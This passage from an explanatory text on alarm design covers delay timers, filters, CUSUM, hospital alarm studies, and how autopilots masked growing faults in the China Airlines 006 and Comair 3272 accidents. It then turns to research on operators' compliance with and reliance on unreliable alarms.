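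The late warning may have come too late to help. Once drivers were within 2.4 seconds of a collision, they avoided it 91% of the time without a warning and 87% of the time with the late warning alone. Jones suggests that the limit was too close to the hazard, or that the students were already primed to react quickly. The calculation for 60 mph somewhat supports the first explanation, since a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 3.2 seconds to stop. But the experiment can't show how early warnings would affect drivers over months of use, because Jones programmed only two unnecessary ones for each driver.

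Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, looked more closely at unnecessary warnings. In their simulator, 64 drivers met 17 traffic events during a 27-minute drive. Twelve resolved on their own, such as a parking car that straightened up or a large vehicle that drifted over the line and moved back. The other five would have caused a crash if the driver had done nothing.

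One group of 16 drivers received accurate warnings of the five dangerous events, and another received no warnings. The other two groups received those five warnings plus twelve extra ones, so only 29% of their warnings were accurate. For one group, the extra warnings came two seconds before harmless events, so the drivers could see the reason for them. For the other, they came 100 m before or after the events and seemed random. A car at the speed limit of 35 mph covers 100 m in a little over six seconds, so a fairly small shift in timing was enough to hide the reason for a warning.

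Drivers braked for 82% of the understandable extra warnings but only 35% of the seemingly random ones. The traffic itself explains part of this difference, since drivers without warnings also braked for the harmless events, though less often. Better evidence comes from the four dangerous events that developed gradually, when every system warned correctly. In those events, drivers who had received understandable extra warnings braked more often than any other group. Those who had received seemingly random ones slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.8 for the system with understandable extra warnings, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the system with seemingly random extra warnings.

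Designers who count errors using signal detection theory would class both kinds of extra warning as false alarms, but the two kinds had opposite effects on how drivers responded to the next real warning. An early warning about a hazard that later resolves can teach the driver how the system works, if the driver can see the hazard.

Half the drivers in each group were also paid small amounts to search for phrases on a touchscreen. Without warnings, this distraction made drivers much slower to release the accelerator in the dangerous events. All three warning systems reduced the delay, even the one with random false alarms. Among undistracted drivers, those with the accurate system reacted more slowly than those with no system. Lees and Lee suspect that the accurate warnings encouraged drivers to wait for them. In the final event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, no system had a detectable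 effect.

The experiment could detect only large effects. It also gave drivers twelve unnecessary warnings in 27 minutes, far more than a real driver would get. A field trial that Lees and Lee cite recorded about one warning per 100 miles. They also expect that, over a longer period, drivers could come to find understandable warnings annoying.

### Delay timers, dead bands and filters

The simplest way to avoid unnecessary alarms is a delay timer, like the alarm delay on the bedside oxygen monitor. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and a reading crosses the limit 10% of the time when the patient is safe and 80% of the time when the patient is in danger. If successive readings are independent and each crosses with probability p, the average wait for n crossings in a row is

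(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ)

Without a timer, a false alarm comes about every 10 seconds, and the monitor detects danger in 1.25 seconds on average. If the timer requires five crossings in a row, a false alarm comes about every 31 hours, but detection takes about 10 seconds. With ten in a row, detection takes about 42 seconds, over four times the timer's nominal length, because a single reading on the safe side of the limit restarts the count.

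Real readings are not independent, so the improvement is smaller. If a loose clip produces 20 seconds of bad readings, a 10-second timer won't prevent the alarm.

A dead band reduces repeated alarms when readings hover around the limit. For example, an alarm might sound when oxygen saturation falls below 90% but clear only when it rises to 92%. If the readings are 91, 89, 91, 89, 91, 89 and 93, an alarm with a single limit sounds three times, and the alarm with the dead band sounds once. The dead band doesn't delay the first alarm, but it also doesn't prevent an alarm for a single brief dip. It can also hide a second drop. If a nurse silences the alarm and the patient stays at 91% for an hour before getting worse, the alarm may not sound again because it never cleared.

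A filter smooths the readings before the monitor compares them with the limit. The monitors in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* averaged the last 12 seconds of oxygen readings and took the median heart rate over the same period. Suppose a monitor averages ten readings, its alarm limit is 90%, and the true saturation drops suddenly from 97% to 85%. The average falls by 1.2 points with each new reading and passes the limit on the sixth. A drop to 70% would take it below the limit on the third reading. A single false reading of 60% would lower the average only to 93.3%, so no alarm would sound, but three in a row would bring it down to 85.9%.

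Averaging can also improve discriminability. If the errors in the readings are independent, averaging n readings multiplies d′ by the square root of n, so averaging four readings that each have a d′ of 1 gives a d′ of 2. This doesn't require a better sensor, but collecting the extra readings takes time.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A delay timer treats a reading just past the limit the same as one far beyond it, and it discards all its evidence when a single reading falls back within the limit. Sequential tests avoid both problems by adding up evidence as it arrives. The best-known test for detecting a change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control.

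Here x and d′ have the same meanings as in signal detection theory. After each reading, the monitor updates a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

The alarm sounds when the score, S, exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k is usually d′/2, halfway between the safe and dangerous averages, so safe readings tend to lower the score and dangerous ones tend to raise it. The score can't fall below zero, because a long safe period would otherwise build up a negative score that dangerous readings would first have to cancel out.

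In the following run, d′ is 1, k is 0.5 and h is 4, and the danger starts at reading 6.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The isolated high value at reading 3 raises the score, but the next two readings bring it back to zero. After the danger starts, no single reading is extreme, yet the score passes 4 on the fifth dangerous reading. With h at 5, the alarm would not have fired by the end of the run.

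Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table gives approximate averages for independent, normally distributed readings with a d′ of 1. The last column is for an alarm that uses one reading at a time, with its threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate.

| h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect danger, CUSUM | Readings to detect danger, single-reading threshold |
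|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 25 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 52 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 | 109 |

Each increase of 1 in h makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds only about two readings to the detection time. For a weak but persistent signal, this is a much better trade-off than raising an ordinary threshold. CUSUM also reacts quickly to large changes, since a single reading of 5 would push the score past 4.

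CUSUM still depends on a correct baseline. If a patient with chronic lung disease usually has readings 0.6 standard deviations above the assumed safe average, the score rises by 0.1 per reading on average and will eventually pass any limit, even though those readings are normal for that patient.

### How much a delay would save in hospitals

Simple timers have had the most attention in hospitals. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays*, estimated the timers' effect from direct observation. According to Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, an observer spent about nine hours on each of 24 days in the room of a patient on a ventilator, logging every alarm, who came and went, and what they did. The observers recorded 1,214 alarms in 200 hours.

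Görges and colleagues counted an alarm as effective if a suitable staff member acted on it within five minutes. Only 23% of alarms were effective, and most of those had technical causes, such as an infusion pump that needed restarting. Another 36% were ineffective, meaning nobody came, and staff in the room ignored or silenced the remaining 41%. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds.

From these durations, the researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ineffective and ignored alarms, and a 19-second delay 67%. The extra five seconds make a difference because many of these alarms lasted between 14 and 19 seconds. The researchers also estimated that combining the 19-second delay with automatic detection of suctioning, repositioning, washing and mouth care, all of which can disturb the readings, would reduce the number of ineffective and ignored alarms by 71%, from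 934 to 274. Detecting these activities would therefore add only about four percentage points to the reduction from the delay alone, though other kinds of context might add more.

Alarms are classed as effective based on what staff did, rather than what the patient needed. If a nurse was busy with another patient and couldn't respond to a real problem, the alarm would count as ineffective. Pierson, a critical-care physician, asks whether the delay would be safe and suggests that alarms for events such as a stopped heart or stopped breathing should still sound immediately.

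Adaptive delays apply the same idea to less extreme readings. Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays*, made the delay depend on how far the reading was past its limit. They developed the method from recordings made during operations, where mild or brief threshold violations caused 81% of the clinically irrelevant alarms. The delays cut irrelevant alarms from 3,515 to 931 and raised the share of relevant alarms from 28% to 46%.

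The method also missed 13 of the 645 relevant events (2%), about one for every 200 irrelevant alarms it removed. By the cost rule, that trade is worthwhile only if missing an event is less than about 200 times as harmful as an irrelevant alarm. This comparison leaves out any harm from delaying the alarms for the other 632 events. Schmid and colleagues also appear to have tested the method on the recordings they used to design it, which usually makes a method look better than it will be on new patients.

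*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* used alarms from 562 patients to compare longer delays with less sensitive limits. It estimated how much each change would reduce three common alarms.

| Alarm and change of limit | New limit alone | Extra 10-second delay alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation, 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low systolic blood pressure, 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
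| Slow heart rate, 40 to 35 beats per minute | 82% | 55% | 97% |

The delay removed few blood pressure alarms because the monitor used an inflating cuff, and a low reading remained until the next measurement or until someone dealt with the alarm. The researchers prefer delays to changed limits, but these figures don't support that preference, since the new limits removed more alarms in two of the three cases. Safety is a better reason for it. In a survey they cite, anaesthetists favoured limits of 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats per minute for heart rate, which would make both alarms more sensitive.

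Lowering a limit also delays an alarm, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the patient is getting worse. If oxygen saturation is falling by one point a minute, lowering the limit from 90% to 88% delays the alarm by two minutes. If it is falling by ten points a minute, the delay is only 12 seconds. A 10-second timer adds about the same delay in both cases.

Long timers can be risky too. To estimate the total number of alarms on a general ward, Welch and colleagues used a two-minute delay for both fast and slow breathing. This would suppress nearly all the brief alarms for fast breathing. But the limit for slow breathing was 4 breaths a minute, so a patient could go 15 seconds or more between breaths for two minutes before the alarm sounded. Welch and colleagues did not check whether the alarms they suppressed called for action.

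### What the recordings leave out

All these estimates come from replaying old data, which is a much better guide to how many alarms a new setting would have removed than to how it would have affected patients. The surgical researchers call their figures "hypothetical maximums" because a reading that first set off an alarm at 89% might then have fallen below 88%.

A bigger problem is that staff were responding to the original alarms during the recordings. Some of the short dips in oxygen may have been short because a nurse heard the alarm and turned up the oxygen. A simulation would classify such an alarm as one that a delay could safely remove, although without the alarm the dip might have lasted much longer. Winder and Kuchar describe this difficulty. More reassuringly, Görges and colleagues found that 34% of all their alarms stopped with no staff in the room.

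Replaying old data can also underestimate the benefit of a delay. Pierson suggests that staff who hear fewer pointless alarms might become more responsive to the rest. If the average response time fell from three minutes to two, a 19-second delay would still bring help 41 seconds sooner. Schmid and colleagues say only a prospective study can establish whether their method is safe. Such a study would need to measure the time from the start of each real event to the start of treatment, not just the number of alarms, which almost any delay will reduce.

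## Trouble that automation hides until it can no longer cope

Delay timers, filters and CUSUM all depend on the reading starting to change when the trouble starts. If automation controls the quantity that the alarm monitors, the reading may hardly change until the automation reaches its limit. This is silent compensation, in which automation corrects for a growing problem without the operator being told. Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* describes it in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes, so that no trend is visible until it is beyond control. Klein and colleagues mention another example, the autopilot on an icy wing.

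### A controller with 20 units of authority

Suppose a cooling system keeps a chemical reactor at its target temperature. A fault starts to add heat, and the extra heat grows by 1 unit every minute. The cooling system can remove up to 20 extra units, a limit engineers call its authority. Each unit it fails to remove raises the temperature by 1 degree a minute.

| Minute | Heat from the fault | Extra cooling | Degrees above target |
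|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 22 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 24 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| 26 | 26 | 20 | 18 |
| 28 | 28 | 20 | 32 |

For 20 minutes the temperature carries no information about the fault. In signal detection terms, its d′ is zero, so no temperature threshold could give an early warning. A real controller would let the temperature drift a little while it adjusted, but that drift might be no larger than the usual noise.

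An alarm could monitor the controller's effort instead, which here is the amount of extra cooling. It could also estimate the time left before the controller reaches its limit:

time left = (20 − current effort) / rate at which effort is growing

The next table compares three alarms. One sounds when the temperature is 5 degrees above target, one when the extra cooling reaches 15 units, and one when the estimated time left is 10 minutes or less.

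| Growth of the fault | Cooling reaches its limit | Temperature alarm | Effort alarm | Time-left alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units a minute | after 200 minutes | 10 minutes after the limit | 50 minutes before | 10 minutes before |
| 1 unit a minute | after 20 minutes | 3.2 minutes after | 5 minutes before | 10 minutes before |
| 4 units a minute | after 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes after | 1.25 minutes before | 5 minutes before |

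The temperature alarm is always late. The effort alarm comes before the limit, but like a collision warning at a fixed distance, it gives far too much notice of a slow fault and very little of a fast one. Estimating the time left corrects for speed, as time to collision does for cars. But if the fault levels off at 18 units, the effort stops growing and the estimate becomes infinite, even though the controller has only 2 units left for anything else that goes wrong. A designer would therefore also want an alarm on the remaining margin.

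How fast the temperature rises also depends on what the controller does at its limit. If it keeps cooling at full power, the temperature takes 3.2 minutes to rise by 5 degrees. If it switches itself off and hands over to the operator, all 20 units of heat act at once, and the same rise takes about 15 seconds.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the plane to the right. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the left to keep the wings level, but it could turn the wheel only 22.9° and could not move the rudder, the main control for correcting uneven thrust. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the following figures from the flight recorder.

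| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50. The plane fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds, rolling onto its back, and he regained control only at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

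While the autopilot was using up its authority, the captain's instruments showed little wrong with the plane's attitude. The wings were nearly level, and the heading changed by about 4° in three minutes. The best clue was the control wheel, but pilots don't normally include it in their instrument checks, and his hands weren't on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

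An alarm on the autopilot's effort, set to 15° of wheel, would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 83 seconds before the bank reached 23° and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The response was fairly simple. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots were to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, which would have restored the autopilot's margin.

Hidden effort only partly explains the accident. The crew knew the engine had failed, and for about 50 seconds the captain's attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right. He didn't notice because he was watching the airspeed fall. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both had continued safely.

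### Comair 3272

The crew of Comair flight 3272 had much less time. On 9 January 1997, the twin-propeller plane was approaching Detroit with 29 people on board, and air traffic control had told the pilots to slow to 150 knots. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings, which the pilots may not have been able to see.

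The autopilot began a left turn at about 15:54:05. Five seconds later the bank had reached 23°, close to the autopilot's normal command limit of 25° ± 2.5°. The autopilot started turning the wheel right to stop the roll, but the bank kept growing and passed 30° at 15:54:16. At about 15:54:21 the captain remarked on the low-speed indicator. At 15:54:24 the bank passed 45° and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung from 18° right to 19° left, and the bank went from 45° to about 140°, nearly upside down. Everyone on board died.

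The plane had no alarm for a bank between the autopilot's command limit and 45°. A separate bank alert, set at 50°, sounded at 15:54:29, five seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Its manufacturer, AlliedSignal, had originally set it at 40°, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required the higher setting because it expected 40° to cause too many nuisance warnings during pilot training.

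The alert used the same threshold whether the autopilot was on or off. A 35° bank can be normal when a pilot is practising turns by hand, but something has probably gone wrong if it happens under an autopilot that never commands more than 27.5°. AlliedSignal told investigators it would be relatively simple to set the alert at 30° or 35° with the autopilot on and 50° with it off. The NTSB recommended an alert whenever the bank or pitch exceeds what the autopilot can command.

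An alert at 30° of bank would have given the pilots about eight seconds. In one simulator run, adding power three seconds earlier than the crew did prevented the upset, but the bank on the accident flight was still below 30° at that point. Lowering the nose could have prevented the loss of control right up to the disconnection, but the pilots would have had to recognize within a few seconds that the wing was close to stalling. The NTSB said only that a warning "might" have saved them.

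An alarm on the autopilot's effort probably wouldn't have given the Comair crew much more time. The wheel moved no more than 10° until about eight seconds before the upset, and the autopilot's motor seems to have reached its torque limit only just before it disconnected. The effort and the bank grew almost together, whereas in the 747 the effort grew long before the bank did.

The stall warning was late for a different reason. It vibrates the control column when the wing's angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, passes about 10°. A clean wing stalls at about 18°, so the warning normally comes well before a stall. Tests showed that with thin, rough ice on it, this type of wing section can stall at only 5° or 6°, before the warning starts. Another manufacturer, ATR, lowers its threshold from 12.5° to 7.5° when the crew turns on the anti-icing system. This is a simple use of context,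 but it depends on the crew turning the system on.

The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the FAA's inadequate standards and procedures for flight in ice. The autopilot's hidden effort was one of several problems. Flying faster or extending the flaps would have left more margin before any alarm was necessary.

### Handing control to an unprepared person

When automation can no longer cope, the operator has to take over a process that is already close to its limits. *Ironies of automation* explains why the operator is likely to be badly prepared. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may overcorrect like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in process plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to see what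 the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has very little information, and often has to take unusual actions because something has already gone wrong.

Ten seconds after the captain of the 747 disconnected the autopilot, the recorder showed the wheel turned 59° to the right, although the plane was already rolling right. The NTSB concluded that he was spatially disoriented and had probably made things worse. The Comair pilots responded within a second of the disconnection and turned the wheel the correct way, but the plane was already in an extreme attitude at low altitude, and ice had weakened its response to the controls.

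A later incident gives some evidence that an earlier handover helps. The pilots of Westair flight 7233, flying the same type of plane as Comair's, felt a shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The plane rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they recovered. The Westair crew had also turned on the system that breaks ice off the wings, so the earlier handover may not be the only reason they recovered.

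After the Comair accident, the NTSB wanted pilots of propeller-driven airliners to fly by hand whenever they turned on the anti-icing systems. A pilot holding the wheel would feel the growing force needed to control the plane, without needing an alarm. But flying by hand adds work during an approach, when pilots are already busy.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and should also monitor unusual movements in the variables they control. She was wary of automation that degrades gracefully, because people find a gradual failure harder to detect. A system can fail obviously without failing early. The reactor's cooling system could keep running and report how much cooling capacity it had left. If it shut down at the first sign of extra heat, the operator would lose 20 useful minutes.

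Some failures happen too fast for any report to help. Bainbridge argued that a process that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is cheap and simple, but a plane can't be shut down in the air.

### A warning that stopped during the stall

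An alarm can also be quiet at the wrong time for reasons other than silent compensation. On 1 June 2009, ice in the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 made the Airbus A330's airspeed readings unreliable over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying repeatedly pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

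Then the stall warning stopped, although the plane was still stalled. The aircraft's computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and they could not trigger the warning without a valid reading. The plane was now at such a steep angle to the oncoming air that the measured airspeed had fallen below that limit. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that lowering the nose could bring the readings back into the valid range and restart the warning. The warning could therefore start when a pilot correctly lowered the nose and stop when he raised it again.

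French investigators thought this probably contributed to the pilots' confusion. It can't explain why they failed to respond earlier, because the warning had already sounded correctly for almost a minute. *Flying* also reports that the copilots had no high-altitude training in handling the plane manually with unreliable airspeed, which fits Bainbridge's account of a sudden takeover.

An alarm on the controller's effort would not have solved this problem, since the autopilot had already disconnected. Silence from the stall warning could mean either that the wing was safe or that the system lacked valid data to determine this. A separate signal for missing data would at least have distinguished the two. Rejecting readings at very low speed makes sense on the runway, where it would prevent false stall warnings, but in the air, after 54 seconds of valid warnings, a sudden loss of data is poor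 evidence that the stall is over.

### How extra oxygen hides failing breathing

Extra oxygen can hold a patient's oxygen saturation above the alarm limit while breathing fails, as it did for the woman in Curry and Jungquist's teaching case. A standard equation shows how much difference it makes. In healthy lungs at sea level, the pressure of oxygen in the air sacs, in millimetres of mercury, is roughly

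oxygen pressure = 713 × F − C/0.8

F is the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and C is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, normally about 40. If half as much fresh air reaches the air sacs, C eventually doubles to 80.

On room air, with F at 0.21, the oxygen pressure then falls from about 100 to 50, which puts oxygen saturation well below 90%, so the alarm sounds. With 30% oxygen, the pressure is still about 114 and the saturation looks normal. Saturation reaches 90% when the pressure falls to about 60. On room air, that happens when breathing drops to about 56% of normal. With 30% oxygen, it happens at about 33%, by which time carbon dioxide has tripled. The calculation ignores lung disease and the time carbon dioxide takes to rise, but it shows how a little extra oxygen can delay the alarm until the patient is in much more danger.

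Unlike an autopilot's effort, a fixed flow of oxygen doesn't increase as the patient gets worse, so an alarm on the flow wouldn't sound either. The monitor has to measure breathing or carbon dioxide directly. If a nurse or a machine keeps turning up the oxygen to hold the saturation steady, effort is a better guide because the rising flow reveals the decline. In the early sepsis that Lynn and Curry describe, the patient's body is the controller, and the effort appears as faster breathing.

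### Testing the remedy

Monitoring how hard the automation is working can reveal trouble that doesn't show in the reading it controls, but an alarm with a fixed effort limit can also sound when nothing is wrong. Suppose an autopilot has 20 units of authority and gusts briefly demand 16. An alarm set at 15 would sound repeatedly in routine turbulence, even though the autopilot was coping easily and its average effort was close to zero.

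Estimating the time left makes this worse. If a gust pushes the effort from 0 to 10 units in five seconds, the formula predicts that the autopilot will reach its limit in another five. Averaging the effort over two minutes would remove most of these alarms, but it would also delay the warning of a steadily growing fault by a minute. If the fault grew by 4 units a minute, the 15-unit alarm would come 15 seconds before the limit instead of 75.

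The average can also conceal a real shortage of margin. A steady effort of 12 units is safe in smooth air, where gusts might add 2. In rough air, where gusts add 10, the autopilot would repeatedly run out of authority. A better rule would sound the alarm when

average effort + usual size of the gusts > 20

This rule allows an average of 18 units in smooth air but only 10 in rough air, so it needs a current estimate of the turbulence. Even a better variable still needs context. This is also true of breathing rate as a sign of effort in patients, since most of the fast-breathing alarms in Welch and colleagues' ward data would have been brief.

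A designer could avoid some of these alarms by continuously displaying the remaining margin and letting the operator judge it. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists hiding interesting changes and events among the classic flaws in human-computer cooperation, and a display of effort over time would address that flaw. Yet both crews already had a display of a kind in the control wheel. The 747's wheel stayed turned well to the left for more than 90 seconds without the captain noticing. When investigators recreated the Comair flight in a simulator, the wheel moved so far in the last three or four seconds that it sometimes blocked part of the instrument panel.

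## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

People learn how often an alarm is right and change what they do both when it sounds and when it is quiet. Joachim Meyer separates these responses into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is trusting its silence and not checking. A nurse who hurries to the bed at every alarm shows high compliance, and one who never looks at the monitor between alarms shows high reliance.

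In principle, each kind of error should affect only one of these responses. False alarms make later alarms less believable, so compliance should fall. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all to a real alarm because earlier ones were false. Misses make silence less reassuring, so reliance should fall, and the operator spends more time checking the readings and less on other work.

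### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate responses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Over 80 trials of 30 seconds each, the gauge left its safe range 40 times.

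One group of eight participants had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups' alarms were right on 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
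|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' d′ in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance: when the miss-prone alarm sounded, participants responded as fast as they did to the perfect one. They took about four times as long to respond to the alarm that gave many false alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms, and would have done better with no alarm.

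The joystick task gave a more surprising result. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Participants whose alarm never missed a failure had no need to look at the gauge then. Yet the average error was 243 in the group with many false alarms and 182 in the group with many misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 wasn't significant, but false alarms clearly affected performance while the alarm was quiet.

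One explanation is that false alarms are so obvious and annoying that people come to distrust the whole device, including its silence. Another is that the false-alarm group read the gauge early to prepare, since they heard an alarm on 72 of 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubt this second explanation because the group's decisions were slow even after an alarm. They also found the same tracking problem on trials without an alarm, though participants couldn't have known in advance that no alarm would sound. An earlier experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking and found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the raw readings. The eye-tracking data don't show whether the pilots were distrustful or preparing.

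Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found much milder effects. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did a flight-like tracking task while a display showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and an alert warned of any predicted to come within 3 miles. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. It made as many misses as false alarms in the first experiment, and about four false alarms for every miss in the second.

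The extra false alarms did not slow the pilots' responses overall, though they added about a second in some conditions, such as when the tracking task was easy. Tracking error fell by about 11%, which fits the idea that pilots relied more on an alert that missed less. Pilots were also much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ rose from 1.89 to 3.38). Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain the size of this improvement. Slower responses may have given pilots more time to see how a conflict was developing, and the two experiments used different pilots.

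The results are less contradictory than they look, because around 70% of the alerts in the second cockpit experiment were true, compared with 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group of the gauge experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their findings to systems where most alerts are false. Dangerous events were far more common in both experiments than in most real work, so neither shows what happens when an operator goes months without a true alarm.

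### Matching responses to reliability

When alarms are often wrong, most people seem to answer them about as often as the alarms are true. If 25% of alarms are true, for example, they answer about 25% of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded this way. The other 10% or so answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none, as people might be expected to do, depending on the costs.

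Matching is a poor strategy for someone who has no information besides the alarm. Suppose 20 out of 100 alarms are true, and an operator answers 20 at random. On average, the operator answers only 4 of the true alarms and misses 16. If missing a true alarm is 100 times as bad as answering a false one, the total harm is 16 × 100 for the missed alarms plus 16 for the unnecessary responses, or 1,616. Answering every alarm would reduce the total to 80. Even if both errors were equally bad, matching would be worse than ignoring every alarm, with an average of 32 errors instead of 20.

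The same response rate could be excellent if the operator could tell which 20 alarms to answer. A low response rate therefore doesn't by itself show that false alarms have made people careless.

People can also rely too much on a poor alarm. Wickens and Colcombe cite research in which people kept following aids that were less than about 75% reliable, even when they would have done better to ignore them.

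### Two detectors in series

If the operator checks each alarm before acting, the team responds to a danger only when the machine sounds the alarm and the operator recognises that it is true. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse how these two detectors work together. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold won't give the best performance for the machine and the operator together.

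An invented example shows how much the operator's workload can matter. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2, 10 out of 1,000 occasions are dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off for the monitor alone is then about 1. An operator has to check each alarm but, if there are too many, leaves some unchecked at random.

| Cut-off | Alarms per 1,000 occasions | Dangers checked, unlimited time | Dangers checked, time for 200 alarms | Dangers checked, time for 50 alarms |
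|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 165 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 1.7 | 50 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

An operator with time for only 50 checks would reach more than twice as many dangers with a cut-off of 1.7 as with the monitor's own best cut-off of 1. An operator with plenty of time might do better with a cut-off below 1, because a quick check can catch most of the extra false alarms before they lead to unnecessary treatment. A designer who fixes the cut-off without considering workload will therefore choose the wrong one for at least one of these operators. Sorkin and Woods conclude that adjusting the machine to the operator's workload can produce large gains.

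The operator's value as a second detector also depends on the information available to her. Sorkin and Woods model the machine and the operator as receiving information through noisy, partly correlated channels. If a loose clip produces a false oxygen reading and the nurse checks only the number on the screen, she will repeat the monitor's mistake. Looking at the patient's colour and breathing gives her evidence that is subject to different errors.

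In the example, a busy operator chooses among alarms at random, which is probably too pessimistic. Real operators know something about which alarms matter, and field studies give some idea of how well they use that knowledge.

### Filming nurses in a children's hospital

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They recorded 5,070 alarms over 210 hours. They classed an alarm as actionable if it correctly showed the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to an intervention or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' vital signs and heart rhythms, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward were non-actionable.

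The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, 90% answered within | Ward, median response | Ward, 90% answered within |
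|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

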